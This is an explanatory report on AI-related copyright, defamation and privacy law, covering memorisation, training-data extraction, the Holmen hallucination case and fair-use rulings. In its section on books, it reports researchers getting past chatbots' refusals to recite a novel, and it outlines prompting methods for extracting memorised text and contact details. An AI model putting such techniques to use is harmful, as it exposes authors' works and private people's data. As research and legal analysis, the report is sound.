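# Copyright and defamation risks from AI-generated content and from personal data on AI and blockchain platforms

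## How AI models and blockchains hold other people's works and data

Generative models are programs that learn statistical patterns from examples and produce new text, images, sound or video. The examples come mostly from the internet, so they include other people's drawings, films and books, and a lot of information about living people. Blockchains are shared records that many computers copy and keep synchronized, and their past entries are hard to change. People use them mainly for cryptocurrency, but also to trade digital art and sometimes to keep records on individuals. Disputes over how either technology handles other people's material fall mostly under copyright, defamation and data protection law.

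In June 2025 a group of film studios sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company that sells an image generator by subscription. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) sets prompts and the resulting pictures beside stills of the studios' own characters. The studios say the prompt "Superhero fight scene", which names no character, returned Spider-Man. Georgetown Law's summary of the suit cites an even vaguer prompt, "animated toys", which brought up scenes from Toy Story. These are allegations, and the case was still pending in October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). There is also evidence from outside the lawsuit and from other image generators. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two words "videogame,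 plumber" could produce Nintendo's Mario.

The other case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. The answer falsely presented him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received 21 years in prison. It also included correct details, namely the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the privacy organisation noyb, describes the episode. Noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority.

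Spider-Man came out too faithfully and Holmen's life not faithfully enough. Both outputs go back to the way such models learn.

### Training, weights and prediction

The US Copyright Office describes machine learning as building a statistical model from training data, meaning examples of inputs and expected outputs (HHR Art Law, *Sneak peak copyright office releases pre publication version of third report*, 2025). For an image generator, these examples are captioned pictures. The court order in the Midjourney case shows what a working collection looks like. PayAuthors reports that the company must hand over its images and videos, together with captions, metadata and any embedding vectors it has kept. Embedding vectors are strings of numbers that summarise a picture or a text.

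Training produces a very large set of numbers, often billions, called weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model's outputs fit the examples.

In a text model the task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program takes a passage from the training data, hides what comes next, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then compares that forecast with the token that really followed. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard measure of error, here for a single passage:

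L(θ) = − Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, the tokens before it are the context, and θ stands for the weights. A position adds about 0.7 to the error if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. An algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the total error, moves it slightly, and goes on to the next batch of text. To predict well across an enormous collection of text, the weights have to capture grammar and many facts, but they contain no entry for "Holmen" that an engineer could open and edit.

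To generate text, the model uses the same prediction repeatedly. It computes probabilities for the token after the prompt, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step checks whether the text is true. A fluent output that states something false or unsupported as fact is called a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that the ordinary training objective leads to errors even when every training text is correct. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has seen a birthday only once has little basis for predicting it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage of training should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be of little use.

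Errors also build on each other. During training the context is always genuine text, but during generation it includes the model's own output, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes how one wrong token early on can set off a chain of further ones. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen may have developed this way, from a private person's name with few facts attached to it into a crime story that continued as crime stories do, but this is a guess. The correct family details are harder to explain, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* treats the origin of the answer as unclear.

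### From noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn by repairing pictures. The training program takes a picture and mixes in a known amount of random noise:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The original picture is x₀, the noise is ε, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so the last version is almost pure static. The model receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real ε. To make a new image, the program starts from static, uses the model to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this over a series of steps. The user's prompt replaces the caption and guides each estimate.

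This partly explains why the words "videogame" and "plumber" can make a model generate a well-known character without naming him. In LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, He and colleagues counted which words appear alongside a character's name, and found that the most common ones were the most effective at triggering images of that character. If the pictures captioned "videogame" and "plumber" mostly show one man in a red cap, a model that removes noise to match those words will tend to produce him. A model can also retain a single training example closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

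Disney and Universal say that for each output, the service "accessed the data about Disney's Copyrighted Works" that it stores. A diffusion model generates images using only its weights, without opening any picture file. The parties to such cases disagree sharply about whether the weights themselves can legally count as a copy.

### Memory and retrieval

A chatbot may answer from the model's weights alone, or the service may add retrieval. With retrieval, the service first searches for documents and adds passages from them to the model's input, without changing the weights. The model then predicts its answer as a continuation of the question and the passages together.

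Holmen's case shows the difference. noyb reports that the murder story stopped appearing after OpenAI had ChatGPT search the web for questions about people. It adds that the false material may still be in the system, and that Holmen cannot be certain it has gone unless the whole model is retrained. noyb is a party to the dispute, but it is right on this point, because a better answer after a search is no evidence that the weights have changed. Retrieval can also produce errors. The model may combine details about two people with the same name, or the page it finds may be wrong, though in that case somebody can at least correct the page.

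### Blocks, hashes and copies

A blockchain lets people who do not trust one another share a ledger without putting anyone in charge of it. Its main tool is the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from data. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, gives examples from a common hash function, SHA-256. The hash of "1" begins 6b86b273 and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. The same input always gives the same hash, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to calculate the input from the hash. But someone can guess the input, hash the guess and compare the two hashes, so a plain hash does little to hide a telephone number.

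Users sign transactions with a secret key and submit them to computers called nodes. A node that publishes a block gathers a batch of transactions and adds a header that includes a hash of the batch and a hash of the previous block's header. Each full node keeps the whole chain and checks every new block before accepting it.

Suppose somebody alters an entry in block 100. The hash of its contents changes, and so does the hash of its header, which no longer matches the value stored in block 101. Correcting that value changes block 101's own hash, so block 102 must be corrected too, and so on to the end of the chain. The other nodes still hold the old version and will reject the new one.

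Rewriting all the later blocks can also take a lot of computation. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which a block counts only if its publisher has found a number that makes the header's hash fall below a target. In practice, the hash must start with a run of zeros. In a simplified version that Yaga and colleagues ran on an older computer, getting six zeros took about 10.7 million guesses and 54 seconds, while seven took 934 million guesses and 78 minutes. Anyone who wants to alter an earlier block has to redo this work for every block since, and overtake the honest nodes while they keep adding more. Ethereum, another large public blockchain, instead uses proof of stake, where the right to publish a block depends on chance and on how much cryptocurrency a participant has committed.

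The usual description of blockchain records as "immutable" is a bit too strong. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, accepts in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that changes are technically possible if the nodes agree and all update their copies, but warns that the original may still survive in some copies. The usual way to correct an entry is to add a later one that supersedes it, which leaves the earlier one readable. Changes are easier to make on a permissioned blockchain, where an authority decides who may take part, than on a public one that anybody can join.

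Some of the data associated with a blockchain is stored outside it. A transaction contains identifiers for the parties and a payload, which may be a sum of money, a link or other data. Data in the shared record itself is on-chain. Large files are usually stored off-chain, on another server, and the record holds only a link or a hash.

A non-fungible token, or NFT, normally works in this second way. It is a unique entry, managed by a program on the blockchain, that records a token number and the current holder's address. The entry usually also links to a small description file, which links to an image. The buyer of an NFT acquires control of the entry, but the sale does not by itself transfer the copyright in the image. The image may sit on an ordinary web server and can change or disappear while the token remains. The mechanism also does not check whether the person who created the token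 had any right to the image.

### Copyright, defamation and data protection

Copyright gives the author of an original work, or whoever has acquired the rights, control over copying, adapting, distributing and publicly displaying it. It protects expression but not ideas, facts or style, so an artist may draw superheroes fighting, or paint in another painter's manner, without permission. Disney claims more specific expression in Spider-Man, including a red and blue suit with web markings and spider-like eyes. Characters can appear in any pose or size, as He and colleagues note, so a picture may copy a protected character without matching any single frame of a film.

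Broadly, a statement is defamatory if it is false, damages an identifiable person's reputation and reaches at least one other person. Lawyers call this last element publication, and a private message can satisfy it. Countries differ on who must prove truth or falsity and on how much fault they require of the speaker. The murder story was extremely damaging, but it appeared in answer to Holmen's own question. Unless somebody else received it, publication would be hard to prove in a defamation claim.

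noyb relied on data protection law instead. In the EU the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The duties fall chiefly on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. Controllers need a legal basis for what they do, must keep the data accurate, and must erase them when the purpose has ended; individuals can demand correction and, in many situations, erasure. Nobody has to show a damaged reputation. A wrong date of birth can be enough for a complaint, and an accurate entry may still have to go. According to the EDPB, a controller cannot excuse a breach by pleading that compliance is technically impossible, a position it has taken on ChatGPT as well as on blockchains.

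### Who may be liable

Between the original work or record and the finished output stand several parties, and a claimant has to decide which of them to pursue.

| Party | What it does | What it may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Gathers pictures, texts and records, often by automated scraping | Unlicensed copying; collecting personal data without a legal basis |
| Model developer | Trains the model and may distribute its weights | Copying during training; works or personal data that the model retains |
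| Service operator | Offers the model to the public | Infringing, defamatory or inaccurate outputs |
| User | Writes the prompt and may pass on the result | Making or sharing an infringing copy; repeating a falsehood |
| Marketplace | Lists NFTs or images for sale | Displaying unlawful files or helping to sell them |
| Blockchain node operator | Stores and relays the ledger, and may publish blocks | Processing personal data, or holding unlawful material, that it cannot readily delete |

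One company may fill several of these roles. The studios say that Midjourney copied their works for training, runs the service, and shows subscribers' images on its website to attract more customers. Most earlier suits against AI developers focused on training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), while the studios focus mainly on the outputs. That raises the question of whether the company or the person who typed the prompt makes an output.

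Copyright lawyers distinguish direct liability, for one's own infringement, from secondary liability, for helping or inducing someone else's. The studios plead both against Midjourney, so they have a fallback if a court decides that the subscriber made the copy. Midjourney has asked for judgment on part of the secondary claim, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about internet providers. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against those who intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Users may also infringe unintentionally, for example by asking for a plumber and publishing the image of Mario they receive.

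Data collectors are drawing more attention from privacy regulators. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reported that the EDPB announced guidelines on web scraping for generative AI together with its blockchain guidelines in July 2026. Node operators are the least settled case. The EDPB considers that operators who only check that transactions meet the technical rules may not be controllers, but those on a public blockchain who choose which transactions to include, or agree to change the protocol, may be controllers, alone or jointly. It urges the latter group to form a consortium or other legal entity, which would then be the controller.

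## How models retain and reproduce training images and personal records

A prompt can sometimes make a model reproduce a particular training photograph or a stranger's email address, even though the model's weights don't contain image files or a list of addresses. Similarly, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through ten points, and anyone who has the coefficients can calculate each point's height from its horizontal position, even though the coefficients look nothing like a list of heights. Weights that fit a training example closely enough can also regenerate it, with the prompt playing the role of the horizontal position.

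The training objective of diffusion models favours copying. These models learn to estimate the noise added to an image, and with a limited training set, the error is lowest when the estimate amounts to identifying which training image is under the noise. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a powerful enough model with perfect training would generate only exact copies. Why real models mostly produce new images is not fully understood, but part of the reason is that they have too few weights to fit hundreds of millions of images exactly and that training stops long before the error reaches its minimum.

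### What makes copying more likely

Duplicates in the training data are the best documented cause of memorization. Each extra copy of an image pushes the model's weights in the same direction again. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) found that most of the images they recovered from the generator Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in its training data. Even 100 copies make up less than one in a million of the 160 million training images. The researchers searched among duplicated images, so the link between duplication and memorization is probably somewhat weaker than in their results.

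A caption that belongs to only one picture also increases the risk of reproduction. A rare personal name may appear with a single portrait, whereas thousands of photographs may share the words "dog on a beach". When Nasr and colleagues entered the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion returned a nearly identical version of a photograph of her from its training data. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains this mathematically. At each step, many generators estimate the finished image once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerate the difference. If the model has fitted a caption and its picture very closely, the estimate with the prompt can already match that picture at the first step, when the image is still random noise. The exaggeration then amplifies whatever distinguishes the picture from the average one.

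Larger models have more capacity to fit individual examples. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) compared six sizes of the language model Pythia. The smallest, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7% of a set of contact details exactly, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6%.

Training repeatedly on the same data also makes a model more likely to reproduce it. In an experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a version of Stable Diffusion was trained further on a small set of captioned web pictures. After about 8,000 steps, its outputs were as varied as the pictures themselves. After about 262,000 steps, their similarity to the nearest training picture had doubled. Earlier work summarised by Sharma and Martiniani in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests that a bigger dataset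 delays memorisation roughly in proportion to its size, while the time a model needs to produce good pictures hardly changes. A developer with a lot of data can therefore stop training after the outputs become good and before memorisation begins, but one with a few hundred pictures has little time between the two. The small add-on files that adapt an image model to a user's own material can also memorise that material. Add-ons with more capacity memorise more strongly, according to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026).

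Researchers understand these causes well enough to produce copies on purpose. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) did so to test a copy detector, using up to 15 duplicates of each brain scan, a longer training run and a unique caption for every image.

### The arithmetic of extraction

Researchers call the recovery of training data from a model extraction. To test a language model, they usually take 100 tokens of text that they know or suspect was in the training data, enter the first 50 as the prompt, and check whether the model continues with the other 50. The program picks each token according to its probability, so the result can differ from one attempt to the next. The probability p of getting the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

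p = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(x₅₀ | prompt, x₁, …, x₄₉)

The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n separate attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Small differences between token probabilities become very large over 50 tokens:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Attempts for an even chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.61 | 1 |
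| 0.95 | about 0.08 | 9 |
| 0.90 | about 0.005 | 135 |
| 0.80 | about 0.000014 | about 48,600 |

Ordinary prose rarely comes near the values in the upper rows, because several next words are nearly always plausible. A passage counts as extractable if p reaches a set threshold. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) set it at 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts, which requires an average token probability of about 87%. As a check, they tested a novel published after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage scored less than a trillionth of the threshold, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the passages that reach it.

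A test that counts only exact copies misses a passage reproduced with one changed comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that counting near-exact copies as well raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from the model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages with no measurable chance of exact reproduction had a more than 85% chance of being reproduced almost word for word.

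### Pictures and video

Images need a different measure because two copies of a photograph seldom match in every pixel. Nasr and colleagues counted an output as extracted if its average pixel difference from a training image was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, saving an image as a moderately compressed JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on the same scale.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested Stable Diffusion on the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data, generating 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in all. Pictures generated from the same caption normally differ, so the researchers treated ten or more nearly identical ones as a possible copy and compared them with the training data. They confirmed 94 near-copies, or 109 including those that only a human viewer recognised. That is about one for every 3,200 captions,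 in a sample chosen to make copying likely. Imagen, a larger Google model, copied at a higher rate, with 23 copies from the 1,000 most duplicated captions. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that occurred only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. A model can therefore copy a picture that has no duplicates in its training data. The comparison does not show why Imagen copied more, because the two models differed in size, training time and dataset.

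The count of 109 copies is low partly because the definition is strict. A new, perfectly recognisable photograph of Barack Obama did not qualify because it matched no single training image. Most pictures of Mario generated from the words "videogame, plumber" would not qualify either. Pixel comparisons therefore miss much of the resemblance that matters for copyright in characters or for a person's likeness. *MMDT* (2025) found the same problem when it tested generators with 994 captions about named people and their private lives. The outputs showed no evident pixel-level copying but strongly resembled the training images in content. Six of the generators also tended to add the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images.

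A template copy falls between an exact copy and a resemblance, with most of the picture staying the same and one part changing. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found templates in newer systems, including ones whose developers had removed duplicates, and extracted training images from Midjourney's version 4. Sharma and Martiniani recovered two typical examples from an early Stable Diffusion model without using any captions. Both showed furnished rooms into which online shops had pasted one artwork after another. The pasted artworks probably make such pictures different enough to escape a search for duplicates. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copies have since become much rarer in models trained on de-duplicated data, but it still found template copying in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

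Video models can copy both images and motion from their training data. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) prompted models with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public collection. They counted a generated video as a copy if any frame closely matched a training frame. The rate was about 4% for two models, 18% for a third and 20% for a fourth. A fifth model, which was trained on a much smaller collection and generated videos without captions, reached 45%. Between 19% and 33% of the videos repeated distinctive motion from a training clip, which is a privacy concern because people can be identified by how they walk. These rates are far higher than those for still images, but a video has many frames that could match, and the threshold for a match was different.

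Chen and colleagues tested models that are now old, and little research covers newer ones. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (October 2026) notes that nearly all existing work concerns still images and copying from training data. Many people now make videos by uploading a picture and asking a model to animate it. If the picture shows a protected character, the video can copy that character even if the model has memorised nothing, and no extraction test would reveal this.

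### Books

Cooper and colleagues studied open-weight language models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. With the weights, they could calculate p directly instead of generating a passage thousands of times. For each of 14 models, they moved a 100-token window through 200 books, ten characters at a time. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training.

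Almost nothing could be extracted from most models for most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model with the highest rates, an average of only about 0.6% of passages were extractable across Books3. But the model had retained nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages with at least an even chance of exact reproduction covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, and those with at least a 1% chance covered 91%. Given the book's first few words, the model generated a nearly perfect copy of all 304 pages.

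A book can be present in a model's weights even if its score is low, because the score depends partly on prompt length. The extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in the same model rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A high score for a short passage also doesn't prove that the model was trained on the book, since the passage may appear in other sources. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could continue a few passages from one such book, but they were quotations from the Bible and a speech by Obama that it had probably learned from other sources.

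Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see the weights and the companies add safeguards against reciting protected text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 books on four services in August and September 2025. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. For the first Harry Potter novel, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, without any attempt to get around their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. Once the researchers overcame the refusals, Claude produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. The settings differed between services, so the percentages are not directly comparable, and all four models now have successors.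 The results show that a commercial service can contain most of a novel and that its safeguards may not prevent users from extracting it.

Popular books seem vulnerable to memorisation by models across the industry. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that models from three providers had memorised the same parts of the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90. The most likely reason is that the companies' training data contain the same widely copied passages.

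### Contact details, faces and medical scans

Because personal records are often short, models can easily reproduce them, but invented records are also easy to mistake for memorized ones. For example, language models readily write plausible email addresses. Only a comparison with the training data can show whether such an address belongs to anybody, and for most commercial models that data is secret.

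*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) recovered one person's name, email address, telephone and fax numbers and postal address from a language model. Subramani and colleagues later measured how often this happens, using 483 contact details and internet addresses from the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. They gave the models up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each item. The largest model completed about 20% of the email addresses exactly, but 3% to 5% of the telephone numbers. They estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses, so even a much lower rate would affect many people.

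Strangers may not need the 80 tokens that come before somebody's address, which most of them would not have. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that prompted GPT-J, an open model of similar size, with only a blank email header. In 5,000 replies the model produced, on average, 374 different addresses from the published emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, which are part of its training data.

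Other results are more reassuring. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) found few exact matches in a small multilingual model, with one email address in English and 17 in Italian, the highest count for any language. Most appeared when the prompt already contained strong cues. Many work email addresses combine a name and an employer, so a model that knows the pattern can infer one without having memorised it. Telephone numbers follow no such pattern, which may be why models reproduce them less often. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), small diffusion language models reproduced no telephone numbers.

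How well image generators reproduce a person's face depends a lot on how famous the person is. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, entered the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages into four image generators and used face recognition to compare the results with real photographs. Likenesses tended to be better for people whose pages had more visits (correlations between 0.36 and 0.53). For the least famous tenth, the outputs were hardly distinguishable from those for invented names. The generators gave these people plausible faces that probably reflected the gender and ethnicity their names suggested.

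People can check whether a model has memorised a face without supplying a photograph. If it has, repeated prompts with the person's name produce the same face; otherwise the faces vary. With one generator, a test based mainly on this distinguished real names from invented ones 79% of the time, and 90% of the time for the more famous half. Fame is only a rough guide to whether a face has been memorised, though. Of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted, 58% showed a recognisable person as the main subject, and they attributed this to the number of copies in the training data. A model could therefore also memorise the face of a private person whose portrait has spread across many websites.

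The highest rates of copying come from medicine, where hospitals hope to share artificial scans in place of real ones. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained image models on heart, knee and brain scans and on X-rays, then generated as many images as each training set contained. On average, 37.2% of the patients' images reappeared, and 68.7% of the artificial images were copies. Some copies were rotated, slightly altered or missing fine detail. The copy detector wrongly flagged about 5% to 15% of the new images in a hand-checked sample. Even allowing for these errors, the rates are very high, probably because the datasets were small, ranging from 242 to 10,000 images. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) likewise found that models with small training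 sets reproduced their images instead of creating new ones. Dar and colleagues' models used no captions, so copying evidently does not require an unusual caption.

### Low averages and exposed individuals

A model that retained one book in 200 completely and nothing of the other 199 would average 0.5% retention, close to the figure for Llama 3.1 70B. An average over a whole collection is therefore a poor guide to how much of a given book a model retains, and the same applies to a given person's data. Most addresses in a training set appear once or twice and leave no detectable trace, but a model may reproduce in full an address that appears at the bottom of a thousand forwarded emails.

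Cooper and colleagues describe litigation in which authors call language models giant copying machines, and companies reply that the weights hold only statistical correlations and that recitation is a rare bug. Authors can cite the results for *1984* as support, and companies can cite the 0.6% figure. Copyright infringement is generally judged one work at a time, so the book-by-book figures are more relevant. They also bear on the separate legal question of whether the weights themselves are a copy.

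The two sides also disagree about how much effort extraction takes. A company can argue that a claimant who needed a thousand attempts manufactured the evidence, and Cooper and colleagues agree that such a user should bear some of the responsibility. The argument is weaker when a short, simple prompt is enough, as it was for Harry Potter, or when many people use the model. If a million users entered the same opening, a passage with a 0.1% chance of being generated would appear about a thousand times.

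Models memorise some books much more than others, which makes it harder for authors to sue as a group. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about the training of Llama, included Richard Kadrey and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Less than 0.4% of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was extractable from any model, whereas Llama 3.1 70B had retained most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. A US class action requires claims with common facts. Cooper and colleagues conclude that memorisation claims are poorly suited to class actions, because each author may have to show what a particular model retained of their book.

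## When copying works to train a model is lawful

A developer can infringe the copyright in a novel even if its model never repeats a word of it, because training on the novel requires copying it. Verfassungsblog (2025), a website for legal scholarship, lists copying works into a dataset, formatting them, and processing them during training and testing. The developer must first obtain the files by buying and scanning books, collecting pages from open websites, or downloading from a pirate library. It may then keep the files permanently and use them to train later models. Preparing the data creates more copies, such as books split into tokens or pictures shrunk to a standard size, and the training program loads these into memory each time it goes through the dataset.

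One of these steps can be lawful and another unlawful, and the law also differs by country. American judges decide after the copying whether it was fair use, while the EU has a written exception that rights holders can opt out of.

### Four factors, three cases

Fair use is the American defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, they mostly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character and does not simply take the original's place.

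A federal court in northern California issued two rulings on generative models in one week of June 2025. Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude. Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued over the Llama models. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, in a case about a legal search engine.

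Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes a dispute over training data for a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions to which its editors add headnotes, short summaries of each point of law. ROSS, a start-up, wanted a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from the decisions themselves, which anyone may copy. To train it, ROSS had a contractor write about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The trial judge found it beyond reasonable dispute that 2,243 headnotes had been copied.

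| Factor | Bartz (training copies) | Kadrey | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Slightly for |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | For, because the authors lacked evidence | Against |
| Outcome | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

Both California judges considered training highly transformative. Alsup compared Claude to a reader who learns from books to write something different. Chhabria pointed out that people read novels for enjoyment or instruction, whereas Llama can edit an email or translate a document. ROSS could make a similar argument because its customers never saw a headnote. Montgomery-Reeves conceded that this intermediate step "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone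 else's editorial*, 2026), but she looked at the purpose of the training, which was to help people find the law, as Westlaw's headnotes do.

ROSS also relied on older cases that let programmers copy software when they had to, for example to make two programs work together. But ROSS didn't need to copy the headnotes, because it could have written its questions from some ten million free court decisions. It used headnotes because that was easier. The court replied that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted by the commentator Markus Brinsa in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026).

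The second factor rarely decides a case. It counted against both AI companies because novels and memoirs are expressive, and slightly in favour of ROSS because headnotes are largely factual and already public.

On the third factor, both California judges accepted that a developer may need to copy whole books, since a language model learns more from a complete text than from extracts. ROSS had taken less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes and still lost, according to Brinsa, because each headnote is a complete work and ROSS had not needed any of them. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had also ruled against ROSS but counted this factor in its favour, because the public never received the headnotes. His February 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware revised parts of his 2023 ruling, which had left fair use to a jury.

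The fourth factor, market effect, was simple to apply in *ROSS* because the company advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and some law firms switched. Neither group of authors who sued in California could show anything comparable. The *Bartz* plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Meta's expert could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book. A fuller record might contradict the finding about Llama, given how much of Ta-Nehisi Coates's book Cooper and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B.

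Montgomery-Reeves stressed that ROSS's product was "not a generative AI" and created no new expression. Opinions differ on how far her reasoning extends. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Kevin Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should concern companies sued over generative AI. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to knowledge, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect parties to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

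A general chatbot is very different from ROSS, because most of its uses have nothing to do with reading any particular novel. A company that trained on stock photographs to sell stock photographs would be much more like ROSS. The Third Circuit's rulings also do not bind courts in California, where authors and artists have brought many of the suits against AI developers.

### Market dilution and lost licence fees

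A copy normally harms the market for a book by replacing it, as when a reader gets a novel free from a chatbot instead of buying it. The market-dilution argument concerns harm from outputs that copy nothing. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can write new ones in minutes, and if these crowd the online shops, human authors sell fewer books. The fourth fair use factor covers the effect on the "potential market for or value of" a work. Under the market-dilution argument, the lost sales count as part of that effect even though no single output infringes, because the developer copied the novels to build the product that causes the losses.

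Chhabria accepted the argument and thought it would often defeat fair use, though he expected the effect to vary by type of work. Machine-written books might barely reduce the sales of a writer as famous as Agatha Christie, but they could keep an unknown successor from finding readers. He thought news articles were less at risk, since a model cannot learn about new events from old articles. Meta still won, because the authors had barely argued the point and offered no useful evidence. Chhabria emphasised that his ruling covered only these thirteen authors and did not declare Meta's training lawful in general.

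The US Copyright Office had reached a similar view in May 2025, in the pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. It admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory" but read the statute as broad enough to include it. In the Office's view, non-commercial research that puts no protected material into outputs is likely to be fair use, while copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing content is unlikely to be if licences are reasonably available. Most commercial models fall between these cases, and courts do not have to follow the report.

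Alsup rejected the dilution argument. He saw the authors' complaint as no different from objecting that schools teach children to write, which also produces a great many competing works, and he reasoned that copyright does not protect authors from competition by original books. Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren is a poor comparison for training a tool that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little effort.

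Chhabria is more persuasive about scale, but Alsup's underlying objection is harder to answer. The author of a new novel that takes none of an older one's expression would owe nothing, however many sales the older book lost. Harm would also be hard to prove, since an author would have to show that sales fell, that machine-written books caused the fall, and probably that training on protected books made those competitors better than they would have been otherwise. Illustrators may find this easier than novelists, because a client who used to commission a drawing can now generate one.

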